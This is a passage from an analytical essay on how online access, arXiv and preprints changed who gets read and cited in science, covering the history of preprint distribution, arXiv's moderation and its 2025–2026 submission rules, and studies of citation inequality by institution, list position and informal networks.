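The bigger difference is that Evans estimated what online access did to citations after allowing for the general trend, while Larivière and colleagues measured the trend itself. Citations could have spread out because science was growing, but less than they would have without online journals. Larivière and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include online availability, so their data don't justify their conclusion that Evans's effect is either marginal or an artefact.

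The trend also isn't evidence that the internet opened science up. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute the fall in uncited papers mainly to the growing role of Europe and Asia, whose scientists often provide the only citation that a little-known paper receives. Concentration declined mostly from 1990 until sometime between 2005 and 2010, and has since held steady or risen, depending on the method. Kozlowski and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Nielsen and Andersen, which found that the most-cited authors were receiving a growing share of citations. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) finds more inequality among preprints than among journal articles.

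### What each article draws on

Boppart and Staub (2012), in *Online accessibility of academic articles and the diversity of economics*, come closer to testing whether online access divides a discipline. They studied 45,553 articles from 50 economics journals between 1991 and 2009. For each article, they calculated how much of its cited journals' past output was online a year before the article was published. They then compared articles from the same journal and year, which handles uneven trends better than Evans's method does.

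Boppart and Staub measured variety partly by counting the citation steps between works in an article's reference list. If one work cites another directly, the two probably belong to the same literature. On average, this was true of 25 per cent of pairs. Moving from no online access to full access reduced that share by 6.7 percentage points. It also added about 0.2 to the number of main fields an economics database assigned to an article. The effects were smaller, but in the same direction, when they compared articles by the same author.

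One weakness is that the researchers had to infer each article's relevant literature from the journals it cited, and online access may have changed which journals those were. Still, the result suggests that many economists used the web as the variety-seeking geneticist would. It is also compatible with Evans's result, because reference lists can each become more varied while growing more alike, as they would if ten economists all added the same famous psychology paper.

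Boppart and Staub's result is harder to reconcile with the finding that economists were choosing more similar co-authors. The likely explanation is that an economist can use a psychology paper after an afternoon's reading, but an economist and a psychologist working together may need months to learn each other's methods. So online access could easily broaden what people read while narrowing whom they work with.

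*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) used 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers to compare readers who arrived from Bing with readers who came from Google. After Bing added AI chat, its users opened more varied and less-cited papers than Google's users did. The chat feature may have attracted more adventurous readers, which would explain some of the difference. But if the result holds, the narrowing that Evans described came from a particular way of searching and need not be permanent.

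*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) finds that the range of topics in a typical paper has been shrinking in engineering, medicine, physics and the social sciences, though not in computer science. It also finds that the range of work papers cite has stayed flat or grown slightly. *The evolution of interdisciplinarity and internationalization in scientific journals* finds that journals have become both more international and more interdisciplinary. Science therefore probably hasn't simply divided by subject, even if many scientists now work with people more like themselves.

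### Who gets the ten places?

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson give a reason to doubt that an online specialty would be less hierarchical than a local group. People can choose contacts by quality as well as by subject. If the ten leading geneticists have room for only so many contacts and mostly choose one another, a newcomer who writes to them gets no reply, even if none of them has anything against newcomers. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson quote the publisher of an electronic newsletter who wanted only people with valuable knowledge in the discussion and said, "The beginners can have their beginner's groups."

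Jones and colleagues found a similar preference among top universities. If the leading geneticists judge strangers' quality by their university or supervisor, elites keep their advantage even though distance is no obstacle.

Some people still gain a great deal, such as the only specialist in a subject at a remote university, who may have had nobody to talk to and can now join a discussion that once required a plane ticket. But others may lose contacts as a result. In the example, each geneticist abroad took the place of a nearby colleague, perhaps a physicist in a weak department whose best contact was the well-connected geneticist next door. An online specialty is thus mainly an invisible college spread over a wider area. It is flatter for outsiders who had been left out only because they lived too far away, and there is little evidence that it is flatter for anyone else.

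## What did arXiv change in physics, and what did it leave in place?

High-energy physics, the study of elementary particles and the forces between them, was the first field to put its new papers online. Since 1991, its physicists have posted them on arXiv, a preprint server that Paul Ginsparg set up partly to help colleagues whom the field's inner circle had left out. If open access to papers can flatten an invisible college, it should have flattened the one in high-energy physics.

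### Who received preprints before 1991

Physicists used to send preprints mainly to people they knew. For a meeting in New York in January 1949, Freeman Dyson asked the staff of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to make 100 copies of a paper on Feynman diagrams, drawings that help theorists calculate how particles interact. Robert Oppenheimer sent more copies to his own colleagues. Roth (2025), in *Formalizing Informal Communication*, uses David Kaiser's history of the diagrams to describe theorists' personal mailing lists. People who weren't on these lists had to wait for the paper to appear in a journal.

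In the mid-1960s, physicists still shared more than two-thirds of preprints through mailing lists. Luisella Goldschmidt-Clermont, a librarian at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote that the practice tended to create "a privileged class" of scientists whose names were on the lists. Her library already displayed new preprints every week. From 1961 she developed a newsletter that gave each paper's author, title and abstract, so that physicists anywhere could write to the author for a copy.

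The library chose which subjects to include partly by how many CERN researchers were interested in them, but it did not judge the quality of the papers. A physicist in a distant country could get her paper into the newsletter if she worked on a subject that mattered to CERN.

Other fields had the same problem. The American Psychological Association began a short-lived preprint exchange in 1961. According to Garisto's 2019 history of preprints in *APS News*, the association found that the people who most needed preprints often did not receive them. These were young scientists and those at small institutions or in poorer countries.

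### Two plans from the 1960s

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, tried to solve the problem by mailing unpublished papers to every member of its Information Exchange Groups, which began in 1961. The groups grew from 32 biologists to about 3,600 in five years, and by then the postage cost $400,000.

The NIH closed the groups in 1967. Till (2001), in *Predecessors of preprint servers*, reports the official explanation that the experiment had achieved its purpose and grown as large as the NIH could handle. David Green, who chaired the first group, put much of the blame on journals. Editors of several biochemistry journals had met in Vienna in September 1966, and five of them voted to propose refusing any paper already circulated through a group. Major biomedical journals soon adopted the policy. Many scientists also disliked unreviewed papers,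 and American immunologists voted 56 to 39 to end the group in their field. Because the editors' ban was aimed at the groups, scientists could still send drafts to their friends, and the small private circles survived.

Michael Moravcsik, a theoretical physicist who wanted to help scientists in poorer countries, proposed a similar Physics Information Exchange for high-energy theory. *Nature* complained in an editorial about the "clubbiness" of existing preprint networks, but hoped that this alternative would be "stillborn". Editors of *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, also opposed the exchange.

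Garisto writes that the exchange ran as a trial but sent out only a list of preprints, while Till writes that nobody carried out the full scheme in the 1960s. The accounts agree that physicists ended up with a list instead of the papers. In January 1969 the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) sent the first issue of its weekly *Preprints in Particles and Fields* to more than a thousand subscribers, according to *Physicists Thriving with Paperless Publishing*. Subscribers now knew which papers existed, but each author still controlled who got a copy. In the early 1970s, 70 to 80 per cent of the preprints received no requests.

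### From an email list to a server

By the late 1980s most physicists in the field had email and wrote their papers in TeX, which made papers easy to send because it stores equations as plain text. In 1989 Joanne Cohn, a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, began emailing papers on a small area of string theory to anyone who was interested. She collected and sent them by hand, and by August 1991 her list had about 180 members. Ginsparg (2011) recalls in *It was twenty years ago today* that the members were largely younger postdocs and graduate students. The list therefore helped junior physicists, although Cohn ran it from one of the most prestigious institutions in physics.

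At a physics centre in Aspen in June 1991, Ginsparg heard a colleague worry that emailed papers would fill his disk allocation while he was travelling. Ginsparg had just moved to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where he had his own computer with a 105-megabyte disk. He realised that a central machine could store every paper, announce new ones, and send the full text only to people who asked for it. He offered to automate Cohn's list, which supplied some of the first users. The server received its first paper on 14 August.

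Ginsparg expected about 100 papers a year, but 400 arrived in the first six months. He had planned to delete each paper after three months, by which time the printed copies would have arrived, but users wanted to keep them. The server grew to cover other fields and was renamed arXiv in 1998.

Famous physicists helped arXiv succeed. Ginsparg told Garisto that Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, posted a paper on the third day. "That was when the entire community joined," he said. If only graduate students had posted papers, the server might have been just as open, but established physicists would have had less reason to look at it.

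### What Ginsparg promised

Ginsparg wrote that the server would level the research playing field "both internally within institutions and globally for all with network access". By his account, authors had previously mailed photocopies to a small number of people. Researchers lower down the hierarchy depended on the generosity of colleagues on the "A-list", and those at non-elite institutions often got nothing. He thought progress should depend on hard work or insight rather than privileged access to papers.

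Paul Ginsparg promised that arXiv would give everyone the same papers on the same day. With each older method, some people got papers later than others or not at all.

| Source of new work | What a physicist got | When | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopy from the author | The full preprint | As soon as the post arrived | People on the author's list |
| CERN or SLAC list | News of the preprint, with a copy on request | A week or more later, plus the post | Laboratories and subscribers |
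| Journal | The published paper | Often months later | Subscribers and library users |
| arXiv | The full preprint | When the server announced it | Anyone with network access |

arXiv gives all readers access to a paper on the day the author posts it. By then, however, members of an invisible college may have discussed the idea with the author for months, or read what Price called a "pre-preprint".

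Ginsparg's accounts of the old system differ. In a 1994 passage that Roth quotes, he wrote that since the mid-1970s physicists had sent printed preprints to "large distribution lists" when they submitted papers to journals. Practice probably varied between authors and universities, but if many of the lists were large, fewer people lacked access to preprints before arXiv than his later account suggests.

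Physicists in poorer countries told Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, that they finally felt in the loop, and he was still receiving such messages twenty years later. This is good evidence that some people gained, although those who gained nothing had no reason to write. The physicists also said that their own papers now got a fair reading. That is a much bigger claim, because papers that are equally easy to access don't necessarily get equal attention. Even a paper's place in the daily listing affects how many people read it.

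### What physicists read and cite

*Citing and Reading Behaviours in High-Energy Physics* (Gentil-Beccot, Mele and Brooks, 2009) provides the best evidence on reading. Using SPIRES, a database of the field's literature, it found that for over a decade 90 to 100 per cent of the articles in the field's main journals were also on arXiv. In October 2008, when a SPIRES record linked to both versions, users chose arXiv more than four times as often as the publisher's site. A physicist whose university could not afford the journals therefore read the same version as most of her colleagues at CERN.

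Physicists also cited papers before journals published them. When 2005 articles that were on arXiv appeared in journals, they already had about 20 per cent of the citations they would have by the end of the next two years, so anyone who waited for the journal missed the start of the discussion. *Earlier Web Usage Statistics as Predictors of Later Citation Impact* likewise reports that arXiv authors increasingly cited very recent work not yet published in a journal.

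Gentil-Beccot and colleagues also found an "immense" citation advantage for articles on arXiv. In 2008, articles in both a journal and arXiv received five times as many citations as those only in a journal. This is weak evidence that posting a paper makes people cite it, because by then authors who didn't use arXiv were unusual, writing only 3.6 per cent of the articles in two leading journals. The advantage was already twofold in 1993, when few people used the server, but Gentil-Beccot and colleagues concede that early users may have been influential physicists or posted only their best work.

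A change at the *Journal of High Energy Physics* gives a slightly better test. From 2007 the journal made articles free to read if an author worked at CERN, SLAC, certain other laboratories or any French institute in the field. Those articles were cited more than the rest, but articles from the same institutions had also been cited more between 2002 and 2006. Free access to the journal seems to have added no citations, presumably because everyone already had the preprint. These institutions, which include some of the field's most important laboratories, also appear to have kept a lead in citations when nearly all papers were on arXiv. That could reflect better work, prestige or both.

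arXiv may have given some active scientists little access they didn't already have. *arXiv e-prints and the journal of record* (Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2013) quotes a 2005 study by Kurtz and colleagues, which found no significant group of astronomers who wrote for major journals but lacked sufficient access to the core literature. However, such a comparison would not include people who never published in a major journal because they lacked access, and Ginsparg was most concerned about people like them.

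The studies of high-energy physics also don't separate readers at small universities from readers at the big laboratories. Physicists clearly began using papers earlier and mostly through a source open to all, but we don't know how much this helped physicists outside the major centers.

### Why most other fields did not follow

Larivière and colleagues compared 744,583 arXiv papers with the journal literature and found that only a few specialties used the server extensively. They cite a 2007 estimate that 18.5 per cent of mathematics articles were on arXiv, at a time when the share in high-energy physics was close to 100 per cent. Astronomers also posted many preprints, but readers of four astronomy journals almost completely stopped opening the preprint once the published version came out, whereas particle physicists still preferred arXiv.

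Copying arXiv's technology was not enough to make a preprint server succeed. The Chemistry Preprint Server closed after four years, and Nature Precedings, a server for the life sciences, attracted only about 2,000 preprints in six years. In 1999 the director of the NIH proposed an online archive for biomedicine, but opposition from journals ended the plan to include preprints within four months. Even the American Physical Society's server, which opened in 1996, closed within a few years.

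The sociologist Rob Kling and his co-authors argued that a publishing model that works in one field may not work in another, as Larivière and colleagues note. According to Till's summary, Ginsparg explained that the model worked in physics because the people who wrote high-energy papers were almost the same people who read and reviewed them. They already exchanged preprints and used TeX as a shared format. They had little to patent, and they dated a discovery from when the preprint circulated. Biologists generally credited only refereed articles, so a biologist who posted early had reason to fear that a rival would publish first.

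Roth concludes that arXiv inherited its way of working from a particular community, which may limit how far other fields can copy it. He cites Gunnarsdóttir (2005), who saw arXiv as complementing traditional publication. Consistent with this view, about 70 per cent of the papers on the server around 2000 later appeared in journals and another 20 per cent in conference proceedings. Ginsparg made an existing exchange of drafts much larger and faster, but a server alone did not create one where scientists did not want to share them.

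Habits can change, though. Biologists were posting more than 2,000 papers a month on bioRxiv by 2019, six years after it opened, and medical researchers shared preprints faster than ever before during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Talk, training and credit

Theorists need more than papers. Kaiser found that young physicists learned to use Feynman diagrams by working alongside someone who already used them. Postdocs then carried the method to their next universities, and preprints helped them keep up once they were apart. Collins's argument that laser builders rely on unwritten skills therefore applies to at least some theory too.

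The anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who studied particle physicists in the 1980s, observed that they scanned preprints "primarily to find out who to talk to". They did most of their scientific work in discussion, and papers served more to record who deserved credit. Her research is older than arXiv, so it can't show how physicists behaved afterwards. But arXiv automated only the exchange of papers. A physicist in a small department could use it to find out who to talk to, but those people could still ignore her emails.

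The same network of conversations affected who got credit. Dyson published an article on Feynman's diagrams before Feynman did, but physicists already knew the idea was Feynman's and gave him the main credit. An unknown physicist without such witnesses can now claim credit by pointing to a public, dated preprint, provided they can get it onto the server. Goldschmidt-Clermont had found that physicists welcomed her newsletter for a similar reason.

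### How a paper gets onto arXiv

Anyone can read arXiv, but an author's first paper in a subject area now requires an endorsement from an established arXiv author. In arXiv's early years, Ginsparg hardly needed to control what appeared there, because almost everyone on the internet was an academic.

Endorsers must have posted a minimum number of papers in the area, which varies by subject, between three months and five years earlier. The newcomer sends one of them a six-character code, and the endorser enters it on a form to vote for or against. Endorsers should know the author or look at the paper, and make sure that it belongs in the subject, but they don't have to check that the work is correct. arXiv advises graduate students to ask their supervisor. People without a supervisor can look up related papers, see which of their authors may endorse, and write to one they don't know.

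Software helps screen and classify each paper submitted to arXiv, and volunteer moderators decide whether it is of interest to the field and in the right category. Hutterer (2026), in *Big Change for Information Exchange*, describes this as a minimum standard, not a test of whether the science is right. Moderators can reject a paper or move it to a category where fewer of the intended readers may see it. Authors can appeal, but they get no detailed feedback, according to arXiv's guide *Appealing a moderation decision*. If the appeal fails, they can ask the section head to review how moderators handled the case, but the head is very unlikely to overrule a moderator on a paper's content.

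In passages Roth quotes from *Automating the Horae* (2016), a critical study of these filters, Reyes-Galindo argues that getting onto arXiv can depend heavily on institutional resources and on following mainstream research programmes. Software may flag authors who have little contact with a research community or who work on slightly unorthodox topics, and moderators may then reject or reclassify their papers. CERN's librarians also drew boundaries around the field, but a physicist they left out could still send photocopies to the same people as before.

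arXiv defends its checks as a cheap way to keep the server relevant to scientists, and points out that people whom it turns away can use a journal or their own website. For high-energy physicists that is a poor substitute. Ginsparg told Garisto that for them arXiv was a daily source of all new work, and "If it's not there, then it may as well not exist."

### Tighter rules since 2025

AI tools have made papers much easier to write, and submissions to arXiv have grown accordingly. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, a record that led to almost 9,000 support tickets in a month. arXiv, which became an independent non-profit organisation in July 2026, has responded with a series of new rules.

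| Start | Rule |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must already have passed peer review |
| 21 January 2026 | A university email address is no longer enough for a first-time author, who needs an endorsement |
| May 2026 | Authors risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked AI output |
| 1 October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at once |

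Authors who write in another language must now also provide an English version.

The endorsement rule probably matters most to peripheral scientists. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was a response to fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026). Before January, someone with an address at a recognised university could usually post without knowing anybody in the field. The new rule favours people with contacts. A doctoral student in a strong department can ask her supervisor for an endorsement, but one in a department where nobody uses arXiv has to persuade a stranger.

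Independent researchers generally needed an endorser under both rules. One of them published an *Open Letter* (2026) arguing that the requirement puts some groups at a structural disadvantage, and proposing that arXiv accept provisional submissions from newcomers and review them itself. According to the letter, arXiv replied "we cannot make exceptions", even after the author disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. Provisional review would help people with no contacts, but it would add work for moderators who already have too much.

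arXiv's ban on unchecked AI output requires what its scientific director calls "incontrovertible evidence" (the magazine CERN Courier, 2026), such as references to papers that don't exist. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). Authors may use AI if they disclose it and the work meets arXiv's standards.

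Most scientists write far fewer than two papers a month, so the October limit should rarely affect them. It applies only to whoever submits the paper, and the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. A prolific author working alone can't do that, and rejected papers count towards the total. Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, at a time when AI tools let people go from a question to a result in days. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures.

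Having no limit would harm outsiders too. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can delay other people's work by days or weeks. A well-connected physicist can email her paper to colleagues in the meantime, but someone who relies on arXiv to reach them has to wait. The delay partly restores the head start for well-connected physicists that Ginsparg wanted to remove.

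### A field with no control group

It is hard to measure what arXiv did for outsiders because there is no comparable version of physics that developed without it. Unlike BITNET, which universities joined at different times, arXiv opened to everyone in a subfield at once, just as email was becoming routine and the web was about to spread. A simple comparison of physics before and after 1991 therefore can't separate arXiv's effects from those of email and the web.

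Chemistry and biology are poor substitutes for the missing comparison because their scientists had different habits before 1991, and those habits help explain why they did not adopt preprints. Comparing papers within physics has a similar flaw, since authors chose whether to post them.

Without Ginsparg, physicists would probably still have given up photocopies before long. Cohn's list was already working, and SLAC's librarians had told Ginsparg in the late 1980s that they wanted to store full papers online but lacked the staff. Someone else might well have built a similar server within a few years. In that case, much of the change in access came from cheap computing and an existing preprint culture, and arXiv made it happen sooner.

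A more useful test would compare how soon physicists at small universities and at the major laboratories cited new work, before and after 1991. If the gap narrowed, that would be good evidence that physicists at small universities had gained earlier access, but it would not isolate arXiv's effect. It also would not show whether anyone at the laboratories had begun to read the small universities' papers.

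## Who gets read and cited when anyone can post a paper?

A physicist at a small university can post a paper on arXiv the same morning as a rival at CERN, but readers still choose which one to open. arXiv also limits who can post. *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of new authors fell by about 13 per cent after arXiv tightened its endorsement rules in December 2025 and January 2026, with most of the drop in fields where researchers have few co-authors. Citations are more unequal among preprints than among journal articles, and authors who are already well known seem to benefit most.

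### Preprints and similar journals

Chiaki Miura and Ichiro Sakata of the University of Tokyo compared the two in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*. They took preprints posted on arXiv and bioRxiv from 2015 to 2019 and sorted them into 17 categories, such as astrophysics and evolutionary biology. They matched each category with ten journals that covered similar subjects, were about as old and had a similar average number of citations. Then they calculated the Gini coefficient of citations over five years and measured the gap as

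z = (Gini of the preprints − average Gini of the matched journals) / standard deviation of the journals' Ginis

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the preprints' Gini coefficient exceeds the journals' average. For example, if the journals average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the preprints have a Gini of 0.75, then z = 3. The z-score was above zero in all 17 categories, meaning the preprints were more unequal than the journal average. It tended to be higher in older categories, so the inequality doesn't seem to fade as a field gets used to preprints.

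One possible reason is that people find papers through other papers' reference lists, so a paper with many citations attracts more. Network scientists call this preferential attachment. In their model, a paper's chance of getting the next citation is

chance = c^α / (sum of c^α over all papers)

where c is the number of citations it already has. If α is 1, a paper with ten citations is ten times as likely to get the next one as a paper with a single citation. If α is 1.3, it is about 20 times as likely. In simulations, preferential attachment needed an α of about 1.3 to produce, by itself, the Gini coefficient of 0.88 that Miura and Sakata found for preprints as a whole. The real α was below 1, and no higher for preprints than for journal articles.

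So preferential attachment can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers measured it in papers that were four years old, and a paper that pulled ahead in its first few weeks would already have had its lead.

Miura and Sakata next examined 935,363 authors who had published both preprints and journal articles. They compared the tenth whose journal articles had the most citations for their field with everyone else. The ratio of the top group's citations to other people's was higher for preprints than for journal articles, which suggests that fame counts for more among preprints. Choosing the top group by journal citations makes this result more convincing, because some authors will have got in through one lucky article, which exaggerates the group's lead in journals more than its lead in preprints. Miura and Sakata suggest that people hesitate to cite an unreviewed paper by someone they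 have never heard of.

### Is the comparison fair?

Miura and Sakata concede that they could not match the number of papers. Every category had several times as many preprints as a typical matched journal had articles.

| Category | Preprints | Articles in a typical matched journal | Preprints per article | Gap in inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter physics | 31,766 | 1,650 | 19 | Largest |
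| Astrophysics | 21,622 | 462 | 47 | Second largest |
| Mathematics | 168,088 | 627 | 268 | Marked |
| Behavioural biology | 25,463 | 247 | 103 | Among the smallest |
| Nonlinear science | 3,797 | 623 | 6 | Among the smallest |

Having more papers doesn't necessarily raise the Gini coefficient. If the logarithms of citation counts follow a bell curve, the coefficient depends only on the curve's spread. But a large increase in papers could widen that spread, since researchers can't read ten times as much as before and more papers will get no attention. The table only weakly supports this idea. Behavioural biology has far more preprints per journal article than condensed matter physics, yet its gap is much smaller.

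A more serious problem is that editors sort papers into journals by expected importance, while a preprint category contains everything. Imagine a modest journal whose articles all get 2 citations and a famous one whose articles all get 20. The Gini coefficient is 0 within each journal. If the two journals publish equally many articles, and every author first posts a preprint that gets the same number of citations, the coefficient for the preprints is 0.41. Nobody has favoured a famous name, and the inequality comes entirely from mixing the two groups. Miura and Sakata compared each category with individual journals, so some of their gap probably arises this way. A comparison with all the journals in a field put together would be fairer. (The citation database also covered only 67 per cent of the arXiv preprints and 26 per cent of those on bioRxiv.)

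The mixing problem affects their result on well-known authors much less, because that test compares the same people in both places.

### The same paper before and after publication

Nishioka, Färber and Saier (2022), in *How Does Author Affiliation Affect Preprint Citation Count?*, took 36,628 bioRxiv preprints that journals later published and counted citations to both versions of each paper during the two years after the preprint appeared. They averaged the citations to each institution's preprints and to its published versions, using a logarithmic scale so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate. Inequality across about 800 institutions, measured by the Gini coefficient, was 0.23 for preprints and 0.12 for published versions. Across countries it was 0.18 and 0.10.

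This design largely controls for quality. If Stanford's papers are better than those of a little-known college, they should be better in both versions. Quality can explain Stanford's lead in citations, but not why that lead is larger before publication than after. Nishioka and colleagues conclude that peer review reduces a bias towards certain institutions. They cite a survey of almost 4,000 researchers, 35 per cent of whom said that an author's institution was extremely or very important for judging whether a preprint is credible.

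The preprint and published versions of a paper did not have equal time to collect citations. Journals published more than half of the papers within eight months, and citations to the preprints levelled off after about ten months. Among preprints that later appeared in the journal *PLOS ONE*, 82 per cent had no citations, compared with 17 per cent of the published versions.

When citations are this rare, luck alone creates inequality between institutions. Suppose every institution has five equally good papers and readers cite papers at random. If an institution's five preprints get 1 citation between them on average, and the published versions get 15, the Gini coefficient across institutions will be about 0.52 for preprints and 0.15 for published versions. Real institutions often have more papers, and the logarithmic scale changes the exact values, but some of this effect must remain.

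Nishioka and colleagues partly checked for this by grouping papers according to how long publication took. Preprints were more unequal in almost every group, even when the preprint had been available for most of the two years before the journal version came out. But the gap was narrower for papers with longer waits, as it would be if luck explained part of it.

The design also assumes that revision improves all papers equally. If reviewers do more for authors at weaker institutions, citations to the published versions will be more equal because the papers have become closer in quality. Readers may also pay less attention to the authors' institution once a paper carries the name of a journal such as *Nature*. Papers that ended up in *Nature* spent an average of 10.6 months as preprints, compared with 6.9 months for those in *PLOS ONE*, so they had longer to collect citations as preprints.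 The longer wait could also account for some of the lead that Miura and Sakata found for well-known authors.

It is also unclear whether the most prestigious places gained. The United States and Britain ranked higher for citations to preprints than to published versions, but so did Kenya and Tanzania. Switzerland ranked lower, as did China, Japan and Mexico. Reputation seems fairly likely to count for more before peer review than after it, but the difference is smaller than the gap between 0.23 and 0.12.

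If peer review does spread attention more evenly, papers that never go through it will miss that benefit. These papers matter more than they used to, because journals increasingly cite preprints that no journal has published (Miura and Sakata, 2026, *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*).

### The top of the daily list

Some papers also get an early lead by luck. arXiv announces new papers on weekdays, in roughly the order in which authors submitted them. In 2002–2004 the astrophysics list averaged about 30 papers a day, with full abstracts, and a reader saw only the first two without scrolling. The deadline was 4 p.m. in New York, and a paper sent just afterwards went to the top of the next day's list. Many authors evidently knew this, because arXiv received five times as many astrophysics papers in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period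 outside the half-hour around it.

Authors who race for first place may be promoting their best work, so comparing the top of the list with the bottom would confuse the effect of position with that of quality. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) therefore looked separately at papers that reached the top by accident, either because nobody had submitted right after the deadline or because an administrator had removed the paper above. The table shows how much higher the median was for first-place papers than for those further down.

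| Field | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, papers there by accident | Early downloads, papers there by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | +50% | +38% | +44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +46% |

Only 147 astrophysics papers reached first place by accident, so the 44 per cent figure is uncertain. The evidence is firmer for the first three places together, where papers that landed there by accident had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in tenth place or lower. A paper holds its position for one day, and the site does not show that position afterwards, yet the difference in citations was still there years later. Haque and Ginsparg attribute this to extra readers on the first day, who produce a few early citations that lead more people to the paper. Miura and Sakata's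 test on four-year-old papers could easily miss an advantage that began this way.

A lucky position on the list is not an elite advantage, since anyone can submit a paper at one minute past four. But 4 p.m. in New York is the middle of the night in China and Japan, so papers from Asia tended to land in the middle of the list. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) reports that they also had about 30 per cent fewer citations at the median than papers from Europe and North America.

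Position doesn't fully explain that gap. In the middle of the high-energy theory list, papers from Asia had the same median as papers from Europe and North America combined, 8 citations. Among papers that reached first place by accident, those from Asia still had 8, while the others had 12. This comparison includes only about 80 papers from Asia, but it suggests that a good position may be worth more to authors whom readers already recognise. (The last papers on the two high-energy lists also did better than those in the middle, perhaps because some readers start from the bottom.)

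arXiv has since divided astrophysics into shorter lists, but citations still vary with timing. Sharma and Desai (2026) studied 37,173 astronomy papers that six journals published between 2020 and 2023. Those submitted at weekends had 12 to 26 per cent fewer citations at the median in five of the journals, and the sixth showed a similar difference that could be chance. Weekend papers all appear in the long Monday list, where they compete with more papers, but people who submit at weekends may also differ from those who don't. Papers sent late on Friday join the same list, so comparing them with weekend papers would help to separate the two explanations. Sharma and Desai leave this for later work.

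An institution's rank also affects who sees a paper, though perhaps less than the citation figures suggest. In a survey at ICML 2021, a machine-learning conference, reviewers had come across about 11 per cent of the preprints from top-ten institutions and 7 per cent of those from other institutions.

### Ideas that travel with new professors

An idea can also spread when people who know it change jobs, as Feynman diagrams did when postdocs carried them to new universities. Researchers tested whether this still happens in computer science, using hiring records for all 205 doctorate-granting departments in the United States and Canada and about 200,000 papers by their professors. They followed five topics: deep learning, topic modelling, incremental computation, quantum computing and mechanism design. They counted a department as having acquired a topic by hiring if its first work on the topic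 came from a new professor who had worked on it before being hired.

Departments took up the topics 241 times in total, and in 88 of these cases (37 per cent) a new professor brought the topic. In 81 per cent of the 88, the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. Professors mostly move in the same direction, and only 12 per cent work at a more prestigious department than the one that trained them. Half of all the professors trained at just 18 departments.

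To check for coincidence, the researchers shuffled the papers' titles at random and counted again. Hiring accounted for more cases in the real data than in the shuffled data for all five topics, and for four of them the difference was too large to be explained by chance. The exception was deep learning, which may have been so attractive that departments took it up without waiting to hire anyone.

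The researchers then simulated how far an idea would spread if hiring were the only route. One department starts with the idea. Each of its graduates who is now a professor elsewhere gives it one chance, with probability p, to pass the idea to that professor's department, which can then pass it on in the same way. A better idea has a higher p. If p is 0.1, a department with 50 such graduates, all in different places, will pass the idea to about five departments at the first step. A department with two such graduates has an 81 per cent chance of not passing it on at all.

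The best ideas spread widely from almost any department, although those from the lowest-ranked departments were unlikely to reach the whole network. The starting department mattered most for weaker ideas. The p an idea needed to spread equally far rose exponentially as its home department's rank fell, so each step down the ranking, from one tenth of departments to the next, multiplied the required p by the same factor. If that factor were 1.25 (an invented figure), an idea from the bottom tenth would need a p about 7.5 times as high as one from the top tenth. Since p can't exceed 1, no idea from the bottom tenth could then spread as far as one from the top tenth with a p above 0.13.

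The model's result follows partly from its assumptions. Ideas move only from departments that train professors to departments that hire them, so a department whose graduates rarely become professors can spread almost nothing. The researchers relaxed this rule by letting each department that had the idea sometimes pass it to one random department that its hiring links did not reach. These jumps helped the lowest-ranked departments a little but left most of the gap. However, a preprint server reaches every department each weekday, and a single random jump represents that poorly. In 63 per cent of the cases in the real data, the topic did not arrive with a new professor, and some of those departments may well have learned of it by reading.

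Hiring gives prestigious departments an advantage that open access to papers can't remove. A professor who has worked on a topic for years can teach it to students and colleagues, and most new professors come from a small number of departments.

### Whom authors thank

Researchers also pass on ideas by commenting on one another's drafts, which is close to what Price meant by an invisible college. Authors often thank these readers in their papers, and the acknowledgements record contacts that lists of co-authors leave out. Rose and Georg (2021) found in *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics* that such help is the norm in that field.

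Danús, Dinneen and colleagues used acknowledgements to map the invisible college of political science in *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact* (*PNAS*, April 2026). From 129,750 articles published between 2003 and 2023 by about 86,000 authors, they built one network of co-authors and another of people linked by acknowledgements. The acknowledgement network was larger and denser, and a scholar's place in it better predicted publication success, according to Reissman's *Want To Succeed in Academia?*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania, where the research team works. About a quarter of the scholars received no acknowledgements, and they scored significantly lower on standard citation measures, Times Higher Education reported in *Informal research ties ‘more important’ than co-authorship* (2026).

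Danús and colleagues matched scholars by gender, seniority, research methods, region and the prestige of their institution. Scholars outside the informal network still did worse than similar scholars inside it, so the difference isn't simply that professors at famous universities get both more thanks and more citations.

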